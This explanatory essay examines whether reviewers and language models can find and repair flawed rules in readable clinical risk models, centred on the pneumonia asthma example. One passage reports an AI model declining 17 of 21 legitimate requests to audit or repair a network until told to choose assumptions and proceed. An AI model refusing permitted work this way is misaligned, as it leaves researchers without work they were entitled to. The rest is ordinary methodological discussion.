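The group missed a chest pain pattern that lowered predicted risk more than the asthma pattern it found. Figures that Lengerich and colleagues later published imply that a predicted risk of 10% would fall to 8.2% with asthma and to 7.2% or less with chest pain. The chest pain pattern may be harmless, but nobody would have known to check whether it was.

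A hospital can reduce this danger by starting with the groups for whom there is evidence that home treatment is safe, rather than using the model for everyone except patients with a known problem. The Spanish trial of home treatment provides some such evidence for two low-risk classes of the Pneumonia Severity Index. The model would then cover fewer patients and save less money. It could still fail a small group within an approved class, such as patients with asthma, because the trial probably included very few of them.

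## How reliably do reviewers find and correct flawed rules?

A reviewer can repair a flawed rule only if a graph shows it and the reviewer notices it, recognises it as a flaw, and chooses a sound correction. If each of these four steps succeeded for 80% of the flaws that reached it, reviewers would properly repair only about 41% of flaws. Researchers have run experiments with doctors, data scientists, members of the public and language models, but each experiment tested only part of this process.

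### Is the flaw visible in a graph?

The program used to fit a model partly determines which patterns appear in its graphs. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021), Chang, Tan and colleagues used several programs to fit GAMs to ten datasets, including the pneumonia records. The four best methods produced different graphs, although their average AUCs were within about 0.002 of each other.

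The models differed most clearly in the effect they gave race. The team trained them to predict re-arrest from the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. A spline model gave race a large effect, while a variant of the EBM with about the same accuracy gave it almost none. At each step, this variant updates whichever feature improves the predictions most, so it can assign an effect of race to stronger features correlated with race. The standard EBM of the time updated every feature in turn and gave race a larger effect than the variant did. Someone checking the variant for racial bias would have found nothing to correct.

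The asthma rule could be hidden in the same way if the model attributed its effect to wheezing or the count of diseases. InterpretML's current default also favours the most useful features, but Chang and colleagues tested an earlier version of the software, so their results don't show how much the current default hides.

To find out which graphs were closest to the truth, the team needed data with known answers. They kept the real patients' features but replaced the recorded outcomes with artificial ones generated by a fitted model, whose curves were then the correct answer. They did this with five kinds of generating model and gave each program the score from its worst result. On this scale, 0 is the worst program in a comparison and 100 the best. These are the results for the pneumonia data:

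| Method | AUC on the real outcomes | Worst score for recovering the true curves |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.853 | 40 |
| Fused lasso (mostly flat curves with a few jumps) | 0.853 | 64 |
| Splines | 0.852 | 4 |
| XGBoost, with one cut per tree | 0.850 | 60 |

The spline model predicted deaths as well as the others but could be far worse at showing the true curves, because it smooths out jumps. In the Boston intensive care records, the tree-based models showed dips in risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, but the spline and fused lasso models showed none of them. Chang and colleagues attributed the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those values.

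But the tree-based models also produced false jumps. When the team generated outcomes from a smooth blood pressure curve, these models still showed a drop at 175 and an abrupt jump at 225. Those are two of the three places where the real records had seemed to show treatment effects, so the fitting method may explain part of that pattern. Chang and colleagues, including Caruana, who helped develop the EBM, still recommended tree-based models overall.

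### Different graphs, same predictions

Even a single program could have drawn other graphs that fit the data equally well, for example by moving part of the asthma effect into the count of diseases. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain why correlated features cause this. Suppose some curve h1 of the first feature nearly equals some curve h2 of the second. Then

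f1(x1) + f2(x2) ≈ [f1(x1) + Δ·h1(x1)] + [f2(x2) − Δ·h2(x2)]

for any number Δ. The additions cancel out, so the predictions barely change, but both graphs do. A large Δ can even reverse the direction of a curve.

In an artificial example, Zhang and colleagues created one feature, X5, by squaring another, X3, and adding a little noise. The outcome depended directly on X5. On test data, the average error was 0.528 for a model with X5 but not X3, and 0.539 for a model with X3 but not X5. Someone who read only the second model would wrongly conclude that X3 affected the outcome directly.

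Pair terms add another ambiguity. Suppose asthma lowers the risk score by 0.4 at every age. The model could have −0.4 in the asthma term and zeros in the heat map for asthma and age, or a flat asthma term and −0.4 in every asthmatic cell of the heat map. The predictions would be identical, but a reviewer who read only the single-feature graphs of the second version would see no asthma effect. Some programs prevent this by requiring each heat map to average zero along both of its features, which forces the −0.4 back into the asthma term.

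A reader can also get the direction wrong by ignoring a heat map. Zhang and colleagues give the example

f(x1, x2) = min(x1, x2) − 0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2

where min means the smaller of the two values. Both single-feature curves slope downward. But if x1 and x2 rise together, as strongly correlated features usually do, the total rises by 0.8 for each point.

Many equally accurate models can explain the same data differently, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Zhang and colleagues favour showing experts several such models instead of one. If a jump in risk at age 86 appears in some of them but not others, the data don't establish that it exists.

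Comparing versions of a model works less well when an effect can move between terms. If asthma looks harmless in one version and protective in another, the second isn't necessarily worse, because the first may have assigned the same protective effect to wheezing. The reviewer would have to compare the versions' predictions for whole patients. Comparing ten versions of the 56-term pneumonia model would also mean reading 560 graphs.

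### Do people notice errors?

Doctors can usually read these graphs. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) showed twelve clinicians eight terms from a clinical GA2M and asked whether statements about the terms were true. The clinicians answered 83% of 360 questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and typically felt certain that they had understood the graphs. But the task was easier than an audit, because the clinicians knew from each statement which property of the graph to consider.

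Data scientists had more trouble when they had to find problems themselves. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 to learn whether interpretability tools helped them uncover common problems with data and models. Participants used either InterpretML's additive models or SHAP, which divides a black-box model's prediction into a contribution from each feature. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. Several of the researchers, including Nori and Caruana, had helped create InterpretML, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its users' difficulties.

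In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 23 expert and novice data scientists. They found that curiosity drove the novices' use of such tools, while the experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency. Caution should help a reviewer who finds a strange curve, but someone trying to save time may never open the graph for a rare disease. The study describes how people work, so it can't show which group would find more flaws.

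Recent research with clinicians has often measured how much they like a model's explanations, which doesn't show whether they would notice a dangerous rule. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians rated SHAP's overview graphs 4.5 out of 5. They gave 3.1 to LIME, which fits a simple model around one patient's prediction. One clinician called LIME too technical for routine use without support.

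### Can a readable model make errors harder to notice?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the common assumption that seeing how a model works helps people catch its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help.

In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. The others saw a model with two or eight features, either with its weights visible or as a black box. These four groups saw the same flats and almost always the same predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

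The critical test was a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models added $350,000 per bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so their prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who saw a black-box model. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs, and understanding the model better didn't help them with the unusual flat.

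The last two experiments suggest why. In the third, participants estimated every price before seeing any model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than similar participants had in earlier testing. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual flats, and the difference between readable and black-box models almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the visible weights had probably overloaded participants, who then missed the strange combination of rooms.

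These participants weren't experts, and they were correcting single predictions, whereas an auditor looks for errors in the model itself. The results are most relevant to a doctor who sees a prediction for a patient alongside a list of terms. That doctor might do better by estimating the risk before seeing the model's prediction, and the software could highlight unusual features such as asthma.

The experiments also suggest that reviewers could sketch the curve they expect before opening each graph, which would make it harder to invent a reason for whatever they find. Nobody tested this procedure on reviewers.

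### Do reviewers judge surprises correctly?

A reviewer who notices a surprising curve can delete a true finding because it looks wrong or keep a false one because it looks right.

The second mistake is easy to make because people are good at explaining things. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) reviews psychological research which found that people prefer explanations that are simple and fit what they already believe. Merely reading an explanation of a claim also makes people think the claim is more likely to be true.

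Reviewers can find plausible explanations for patterns that may not exist. In the pneumonia model, risk drops above age 100. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the drop came from noise or from unusually robust patients, while Weld and Bansal suggested that doctors may treat patients more aggressively once they reach 100. Given the model's error bars, the drop might not exist.

Three years after the paper by Caruana and colleagues, Weld and Bansal wrote that the team had "checked the data" before concluding that better care probably explained the asthma rule. But that explanation was the doctors' guess, and the data couldn't have confirmed it because the records didn't show who had gone to intensive care.

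A reviewer is even less likely to question a curve that seems to need no explanation. Reviewers expect the risk of death to rise with age, so they might accept the whole rise after 85 even if part of it came from doctors giving very old patients less treatment.

Reviewers could also make the opposite mistake with asthma. If Zein and colleagues are right that the immune response in asthma helps the body fight infection, some of the lower risk is real. A reviewer who redrew the term so that asthma raised the risk would then replace a partly true finding with a false one. For admission decisions, this error is less dangerous because it would mainly lead to some unnecessary hospital stays.

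A reviewer's results depend as much on how often surprising patterns are true as on the reviewer's skill. Suppose 5 of a model's 56 terms are flawed, and a reviewer flags 80% of flawed terms but also 10% of sound ones. The reviewer would flag four flawed terms and about five sound ones, so more than half of the edits would be mistakes. In a model with 4,456 terms, 20 of them flawed, the same reviewer would flag 16 flawed terms and about 444 sound ones.

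A model of that size would take over 200 hours to read, and even a careful reviewer would end up with a list made up almost entirely of false alarms. Ranking terms by importance would shorten the work, but it would push rules about rare conditions to the bottom.

### Do reviewers choose sound corrections?

There is less evidence about corrections than about the earlier steps. The GAM Changer study, for example, did not test whether participants' edits improved the model.

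An engineering example shows how a systematic procedure can go wrong. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* describes how engineers edited a model of ground movement in earthquakes:

1. They looked for parts of each curve that contradicted established knowledge.
2. They fitted a new curve to the part they trusted, with constraints such as a steady rise, and replaced the original with it.
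3. They built new heat maps from the edited curves and rescaled them to the range of the originals.
4. They replaced only the parts of the original heat maps that strayed too far from what they expected.

This procedure makes a model agree with accepted knowledge, but it removes a true exception as readily as an error. That may be acceptable where the physics is well understood. In medicine, a treatment or an unmeasured feature can reverse a pattern, so a reviewer needs evidence from outside the model to tell an exception from an error.

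A correction can also harm people the reviewer wasn't thinking about. When Chang and colleagues retrained the re-arrest model without race, its average error rose by only 0.1%, but its error for Asian defendants rose by 6%. There were only 31 of them, so the size of this increase is uncertain. In a similar test on census data, error rose by 0.15% overall and by 5.6% for the 311 people in the American Indian and Eskimo category. A reviewer who checked only the average error would have missed the increases for these two groups.

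### Language models as reviewers

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can process thousands of graphs without tiring and can draw on a great deal of medical knowledge. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to review an EBM trained on the pneumonia records. They converted each graph into a list of value ranges, giving each range's contribution to the risk score and its 95% confidence interval. GPT-4 summarised the graphs one at a time and then ranked the surprises in the whole model.

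GPT-4 named six features: heart rate, systolic blood pressure, albumin, immature white blood cells, creatinine and sodium. It was right to question some of these. The albumin graph, for example, included negative levels, which are impossible. GPT-4 suggested that risk fell at high creatinine levels because of either sparse data or more aggressive care. Lengerich and colleagues favoured more aggressive care as the explanation in their work on treatment cut-offs.

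Others look like false alarms. GPT-4 flagged as surprising that risk fell as blood pressure rose, but low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in pneumonia. It also flagged the steep rise in risk when many white blood cells are immature, which Caruana and colleagues had considered medically sensible. The published list doesn't include asthma, chronic lung disease or chest pain, the three terms that had worried the 2015 team most.

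GPT-4 also made a basic error when Lengerich and colleagues asked it for the average risk of an 82-year-old. It read a contribution of 0.29 from the age graph, converted it directly into a probability, and answered 57.2%. The researchers called this correct, but 0.29 is only what age adds to the baseline log-odds. With a baseline risk of about 11%, the answer should be roughly 14%. The researchers included Caruana and other experts on these models, so even specialists can miss an error in an automated review.

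GPT-4's answers also depended on how the researchers drew the graphs. Moving a whole curve up so that all its values were positive kept its shape the same but changed what GPT-4 emphasised. Lengerich and colleagues had seen human experts who were new to these graphs do the same. The researchers did not test any repaired model or check whether the surprises held in new patients.

### Auditing with planted flaws

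A much newer system did better in a stricter test. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. They trained EBMs, logistic regressions, boosted trees and neural networks to predict death, and also death or dependency, within six months. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies and left the eight originals unchanged.

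Eight of the planted flaws lowered a subgroup's risk score by 1, which cuts the predicted odds by almost two thirds. Another eight reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the last eight added an abrupt step at an arbitrary value. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each risk model three times. It could not see the model's graphs or weights, but it could write code to get the model's predictions for invented patients. The instructions named the three kinds of flaw but did not say that anyone had planted them.

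GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96% (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%), and listed it first in 68 of those 69. An audit typically took 16 minutes. A conventional program found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang had written it knowing which kinds to look for.

All three misses concerned one model, a logistic regression in which a problem with spatial vision lowered the risk score by about 0.29 on average instead of raising it. This was the smallest reversal in the experiment and the closest in size to the asthma rule, which lowers the score by about 0.2. Because most of the flaws were large, the 96% success rate may overstate the chance of finding a rule like the asthma one.

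The bigger weakness was false alarms. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, and 60% of those that a program could check failed a predefined test. Most of the failures described a real feature of the model that was too small to pass, such as a tiny step in a tree-based curve. Another 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model. GPT-6 Astra reported the most problems in the EBMs, 22.5 per audit compared with 1.5 for logistic regression, because EBM curves are made of steps.

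It also reported problems in 21 of the 24 audits of unchanged models. In 11 of those, Liu and Yang could not find the first problem listed. A hospital that didn't already know whether its model was flawed would have to check every report, though a program could do much of that work by querying the model again.

### How many surprising patterns are real?

Liu and Yang also asked GPT-6 Astra to list relationships in the unchanged models that doctors wouldn't expect, and tested these relationships on patients who joined the trial later. For comparison, they tested relationships from a simple statistical scan of the training data and pairs of features chosen at random.

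| Source | Relationships proposed | Held in later patients | Held, among those that first passed a check on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% | 33% |
| Statistical scan | 101 | 28% | 30% |
| Random pairs | 348 | 6% | 12% |

Only about one in nine of GPT-6 Astra's surprises held up, though some of the others may be real but too weak to detect among about 7,600 patients. A reviewer who accepted every surprise would mostly be accepting noise, though deleting them all would lose some true findings. Checking the training data beforehand tripled the success rate and made GPT-6 Astra about as good as the scan. GPT-6 Astra's estimates of which relationships would hold were only slightly informative.

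This test can separate noise from lasting patterns but can't identify treatment confounding, so the asthma rule would probably have passed it. Liu and Yang's planted flaws were also artificial changes to a model's output, whereas the asthma rule came from real outcomes and had a plausible medical explanation.

In a second study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang invented a population of patients with bleeding around the brain and left many deaths among women farmers over 65 out of the records. A neural network trained on these records underestimated that group's risk. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it found the group in all six attempts, whether it could see the network's weights or only its predictions.

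The result depended heavily on how the researchers set up the task. When GPT-6 Astra could not run calculations and had only a one-sentence general instruction, it declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, usually on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. After the researchers told it to choose reasonable assumptions and continue, it declined none of 24 requests. A conventional program again did about as well as the language models at finding the group and repairing the network.

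That program looked for groups whose risk differed from what their separate features, added together, would predict. It would not find the asthma rule, which is the effect of a single feature and so already part of that sum. Finding the rule requires knowing that asthma should raise risk, and a language model's medical knowledge could be an advantage there.

### Could a language model simply remember the asthma example?

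The pneumonia records are not public, but many papers discuss the asthma rule, and a language model was probably trained on some of them. If it warns about asthma in a pneumonia model, the warning may come from those papers rather than from the graph.

Lengerich and colleagues found a related problem when they asked GPT-3.5, an older model, to list surprises in a pneumonia model without providing one. GPT-3.5 invented five and scored how surprising each was. One was that smokers die less often, although the pneumonia records don't include smoking as a feature. GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs to interpret and gave only hypothetical examples.

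Neither published list mentions asthma, so there is no direct evidence that these two models were repeating the asthma story. According to GPT-4's output, its training data ended in September 2021. Lengerich and colleagues first published their work on creatinine in 2022, so GPT-4 probably didn't copy its explanation from that work. It could still have learned from the 2015 paper that good care can make a dangerous condition look safe.

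A researcher could test whether a reviewer is recalling the famous asthma example by reversing the graph, so that asthma raises the risk. A reviewer that still reported a paradox would be relying on memory. The researcher could also hide the rule in a less famous setting, or give the features neutral names. With neutral names, however, the reviewer couldn't use medical knowledge to recognise the flaw, so the test would show only whether it can read the graph.

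Liu and Yang's experiments largely avoid this problem, because a program chose the planted flaws at random and no earlier paper could have described them. GPT-6 Astra succeeded there by examining the models. But the stroke trial is famous, so memory may have influenced some of the unexpected relationships GPT-6 Astra proposed.

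## Could other safeguards replace a readable model?

Reviewers miss some flaws in readable models and raise many false alarms, so a hospital might instead choose the most accurate model available and test it thoroughly. Researchers disagree about whether that would be safe. Those who want readable models often cite the asthma rule, but some of their opponents see it as a reason for better testing.

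### The case for reading the model

In the 2017 slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana asks whether a hypothetical model trained on a million patients, with thousands of good clinical features and a test AUC of 0.95, is safe to use on real patients. The pneumonia project is a reason to doubt it. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning Models for HealthCare*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of a talk on the 2015 study, surprising patterns in the pneumonia data had kept complex models from going to clinical trial. The group could have corrected a neural network for asthma, but not for patterns nobody had thought of.

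Weld and Bansal add that a model can make fewer mistakes than people and still make some that no person would. One such mistake would be sending home an asthmatic patient because asthma looks protective. A hospital's usual checks may not catch these mistakes, because its staff have never had to look for them.

Rudin argues that reading a model also helps a team improve it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and dropping false assumptions about how the data were generated.

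Users can also see what a readable model leaves out. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict re-arrest. It leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. A doctor who can see that a pneumonia model has no term for smoking knows to consider smoking separately.

Rudin's argument about data-entry errors is weaker, because it favors models with few inputs, whether or not they are readable. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, so if clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of the forms will contain a mistake. The GA2M for pneumonia is readable but used 46 features, and the same error rate would put a mistake in 37% of its patients' records.

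Rudin has proposed that nobody should use a black-box model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. Under such a rule, people would probably rarely, if ever, use black-box models for these decisions, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021). This would be hard to prove because someone could always try another readable model.

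### The case for testing instead

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes the opposing view as an argument from consistency, which holds that hospitals should judge a risk model by the same evidence as any other medical intervention. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. A convincing explanation can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from breast cancer patients, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand may be sacrificing patients.

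*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) argues that doctors can appraise a black-box model much as they appraise a treatment trial, for instance by checking whether people like their own patient were well represented in the training data.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) warns that explanations can do harm because readers find it hard not to interpret them as causal. A doctor may then trust a model because its explanation fits the doctor's beliefs, or reject a good model because its explanation conflicts with medical knowledge. The paper argues that trust should instead rest on rigorous validation and on studies of how a model affects decisions. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) notes that many people want causal explanations, which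 explanation methods often cannot provide. Both papers are about explanations added to opaque models, but readers can misinterpret the graphs of a glass-box model in the same way.

Defenders of testing also argue that the model in the asthma example correctly predicted the risk under usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. Their remedy would be to approve each model only for particular decisions, as regulators approve drugs for particular illnesses.

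This answer is right about why the rule was dangerous. But it works only if somebody notices that the model was tested on a different question from the doctor's. That is easy to miss, because a model that predicts death from pneumonia looks like what an emergency doctor needs.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that a hospital can demand both testing and explanation instead of choosing between them. Trials are slow and expensive, and many fail, so developers should use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins. Cinà and colleagues also question the comparison between AI and drugs, pointing to X-ray machines, which only trained specialists may operate, partly because they need to know how the machines can go wrong. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* argues that preferring accurate black-box models could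 reduce the benefits of AI to patients, and perhaps even harm them.

Some critics of explanations accept a use for them similar to what the 2015 team did. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour but not judge its prediction for one patient. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Marzyeh Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. The 2015 team found the asthma pattern by auditing the whole model, not by asking a doctor to assess individual predictions at the bedside. The remaining disagreement is over whether an audit can rely on an approximate explanation of a black-box model.

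### Which tests would have revealed the asthma rule?

In the invented hospital described earlier, 7.4% of asthmatic patients die under usual care, but 20% would die without intensive care. Suppose a black-box model has learned the 7.4% figure, and that 340 of every 10,000 pneumonia patients have asthma.

| Check | Would it reveal the rule? |
|---|---|
| Held-out patients from the same hospitals | No, because the rule makes those predictions more accurate |
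| Patients at another hospital with similar care | No, for the same reason |
| Patients at a hospital with different care | Only if someone compares predicted and actual deaths among asthmatic patients |
| Patients whom doctors treated at home | Only if they include enough asthmatic patients who were not unusually mild cases |
| A randomised trial of the model | Yes, if it is large and reports asthmatic patients separately |
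| Entering the same patient with and without asthma | Yes, if someone thinks of testing asthma |

Testing a model at another hospital may not expose a dangerous rule about asthma, because hospitals that follow the same guidelines may treat asthma in the same way. *From algorithms to action* warns that current validation guidelines do not protect patients from models that are accurate in such tests but harmful in use. The checklist that the American Joint Committee on Cancer uses to endorse risk models does not protect patients from them either.

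Suppose the other hospital sends only 30% of its asthmatic patients to intensive care. About 54 of its 340 asthmatic patients would die, compared with the 25 the model predicts. But total deaths among all 10,000 patients would be only about 3% higher than predicted, so a team that checked only the overall figures would probably see nothing wrong.

Outcomes among patients treated at home would provide more direct evidence. For 50 asthmatic patients sent home, the model would predict about four deaths, but the actual expected number would be ten. A hospital that treated eight or more deaths as a warning would have about an 81% chance of detecting the problem and a 3% chance of a false alarm. To include 50 patients with asthma, it would need records of roughly 1,500 pneumonia patients treated at home.

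The calculation assumes that the patients at home were typical of asthmatic patients. But doctors send home those who seem least ill, and these patients might do well even if most others would not. The Pittsburgh group's later test set contained 280 patients treated at home, of whom perhaps ten had asthma, too few to settle the question even if they had been typical.

A randomised trial avoids this selection but exposes patients to the danger. Suppose a trial has 10,000 patients in hospitals that use the model and 10,000 in hospitals that don't, and the model's only effect is to send every asthmatic patient home. About 68 asthmatic patients would die in the first group and 25 in the second. Comparing the asthmatic patients would reveal the difference, but by the end of the trial the model would have caused about 43 extra deaths. The overall death rates would be 11.6% and 11.2%, a gap that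 chance could easily produce.

Smaller trials would be less informative. The Canadian trial of the Pneumonia Severity Index had 1,743 patients, so a similar trial of the black-box model might include 30 asthmatic patients in each group. About six would die in one group and two in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. A trial is the best way to learn whether a model helps patients on average, but it is an unreliable way to detect a danger to a small group that nobody is monitoring.

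The easiest check is to change one feature at a time and see how the prediction changes. In the 1990s, the group could have done this with the neural network for all 46 features, without knowing in advance which were suspicious. A doctor would still have to separate the dangerous patterns from the false alarms, as when reading a model. The doctor might also miss a rule that applied only to a certain combination of features. In Liu and Yang's experiments, GPT-6 Astra found most of the planted flaws by querying models it couldn't see inside, which suggests that this kind of testing can replace some of the work of reading a model.

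### Asking how the data arose

The Pittsburgh group had already stated in print that its models assumed low-risk hospital patients would also do well at home. The group recognised this problem from how the records had been collected, without reading any model.

Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to make this kind of check routine. Before training a model, they would write down which patients it is for, when doctors will use it, what outcome it predicts, and under which treatment the prediction holds. Van Geloven and colleagues call this description the prediction estimand. For the pneumonia project, it would have shown several mismatches:

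| | What the doctor needs | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Everyone with pneumonia who might go home | Only patients whom a hospital admitted |
| Time | Facts known when the patient arrives | The most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours |
| Treatment | Care at home | Whatever care each patient received in hospital |
| Outcome | Death, wherever it happens | Death in hospital |

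The same check exposes a problem with EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery. Some people suggested using it to help decide whether to operate, but everyone in its training data had undergone surgery. A readable version would have the same problem.

This safeguard takes few resources and puts no patients at risk. Its main limitation is that it gives the same warning about every patient in the records. If the team had rejected models on that warning alone, it would also have rejected the Pneumonia Severity Index, which later did well in trials. The readable model's graphs help a team decide which patient groups to worry about.

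### Copying a black-box model in order to read it

A team that wants to keep a black-box model can train an additive model to imitate it:

1. The team collects records of patients, which need not include outcomes.
2. It runs them through the black-box model and saves the risk scores.
3. It trains a GA2M to predict those scores instead of the patients' deaths.
4. It checks on other patients how closely the copy matches the original.
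5. It reads the graphs of the copy.

If the original model lowers the risk score by 0.2 for every asthmatic patient, the copy should show this. But suppose the original lowers the score by 1 for asthmatic patients over 65 who have no fever, and leaves it unchanged for everyone else. If one in five asthmatic patients is in this group, a copy made only of single-feature curves will again show an effect of about −0.2. A reviewer would conclude that the model slightly underestimates the risk for every asthmatic patient, when it actually cuts the predicted odds of death by almost two thirds for a fifth of them. Heat maps for pairs of features would recover some of this pattern, but they cannot fully show a rule that depends on three features.

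A good match overall doesn't rule out such errors. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases are wrong. The problem is worse for small groups. If 3.4% of patients have asthma, a copy could match the original for 96.6% of patients and still be wrong about every asthmatic patient.

Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports that Babic and colleagues doubt that approximations of a black-box model can deliver the understanding and accountability their supporters promise. The black-box model still makes the predictions, whatever the approximation shows. Weld and Bansal propose, as a partial answer, interactive explanations that let users keep asking for more detail until they are satisfied. This would help a doctor who already suspected something about asthma more than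 one who didn't.

A copy can still suggest rules to check. If it shows a lower risk for patients with asthma, someone can query the original model to confirm the pattern. But the original may still contain a dangerous rule even if the copy shows none.

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues extended the method by training a second additive model on the real outcomes and comparing its graphs with those of the black-box model's copy. Differences between the graphs show where the black-box model departs from what happened to people. The comparison would not reveal the asthma rule, because the real outcomes contain the same pattern.

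In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) accept explanations added after training if developers test them rigorously, but want readable models to remain a benchmark when they are about as accurate as less readable ones. They recommend repeating the explanation on, say, 1,000 random resamples of the data, and reconsidering the model if the ranking of its most important features changes much. They also recommend checking whether those features make medical sense.

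Both checks concentrate on the most influential features, and asthma would probably not be among them. The first check could also give false reassurance, because the asthma pattern was really in the records and should appear in most resamples. Zhang, Xu and Smith use the example of a black-box model of infection in intensive care, which had an AUC of 0.745. One of its most influential features was the use of sedatives. Sedation is a treatment, so before interpreting its effect, a reviewer would need to ask why doctors had sedated those patients.

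### What readability costs in accuracy

In the clinical comparisons described earlier, EBMs lost little or no accuracy. Van Ness and colleagues report that DNAMite, an additive model that predicts how likely a patient is to die by various dates, was also about as accurate as black-box models, and better calibrated.

Foundation models for tables may widen the gap. Developers train these neural networks on millions of artificial tables, and the networks can then make predictions from a new table without further training. The second version of one such model, TabPFN, appeared in January 2025 and was more accurate on average than boosted trees on tables with up to 10,000 rows. The pneumonia training set, with 9,847 patients, is just within that limit. Since EBMs and boosted trees usually perform about equally well on clinical data, a model like TabPFN would probably be more accurate than an EBM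 on some medical tables. The TabPFN result is an average over tables on many subjects, so it doesn't show how large the difference would be for deaths from pneumonia.

Whether a small gain in accuracy is worth having depends on what else the model has learned. Suppose a hospital group uses a readable model to choose 10,000 patients to treat at home, and 100 of them die. If the group used a more accurate black-box model without a dangerous rule, only 90 would die. Now suppose both models have learned the asthma rule, which leads to 43 further deaths. If reviewers have a 41% chance of finding and properly repairing the flaw in the readable model, they will prevent about 18 deaths on average, more than the ten that the black-box model's greater accuracy would prevent.

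If only one model in three contains such a rule, reviewing the readable model will prevent about six deaths on average, and the black-box model becomes the better choice. The comparison also assumes that nobody finds the rule in the black-box model by querying it. The numbers here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, especially how often clinical models contain a rule this harmful. Much of the disagreement between the two sides comes from different guesses about the real numbers.

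### Images and free text

Additive models work best when each feature means something by itself, as a patient's age does. The brightness of one pixel in a chest X-ray has no such meaning, because the same pixel may show a rib in one patient and lung tissue in another. An additive model could give every pixel its own risk curve, but the graphs would be useless to a doctor and the predictions would be poor. Neural networks do much better on images because they combine many pixels into shapes.

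Common explanations of image models are also less informative than the graphs of a GAM. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the prediction. In Rudin's example, a picture of a dog produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Cinà and colleagues explain that when a map highlights a kidney, the doctor still can't know whether the model recognised a kidney or responded to something else in the same place. Rudin thinks developers can build some kinds of readability into image models without losing accuracy, but those models don't consist of risk curves as a GAM does.

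Free text causes similar problems. The word "asthma" in a doctor's note may mean that the patient has asthma, that a parent had it, or that the doctor has ruled it out. An additive model with one term per word cannot distinguish these meanings.

A hospital can combine the two approaches by having a neural network read the X-ray or the note and pass a few findings, such as how much of the lung looks inflamed, to an additive model. A doctor could then see how each finding affects the predicted risk and compare the finding with the X-ray. But the doctor still couldn't see how the network got from the image to the finding, and that step could contain its own version of the asthma rule. For example, the finding might depend on signs in the image that the patient was already receiving intensive treatment.

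An additive model can become too large to read, even with ordinary clinical data. Weld and Bansal add that people will misunderstand its graphs if they don't know exactly what the features mean, as the confusion over the chest pain feature in the pneumonia data shows.

### Are edited additive models in clinical use?

None of the published audits described earlier reports that a hospital adopted its edited model in routine care or gives outcomes for patients whose doctors used one. Wang and colleagues did plan to adapt their edited sepsis model for a large hospital.

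Simpler readable models, such as the Pneumonia Severity Index, are common in hospitals, and some have been tested in trials. The closest example of an edited model in routine use is the kidney function formula from which laboratories removed the race adjustment. The formula is additive on a logarithmic scale, so removing the adjustment is much like deleting a term from a GAM. But researchers can check the formula against direct measurements of kidney function, and they have no equivalent check for an edited asthma term.

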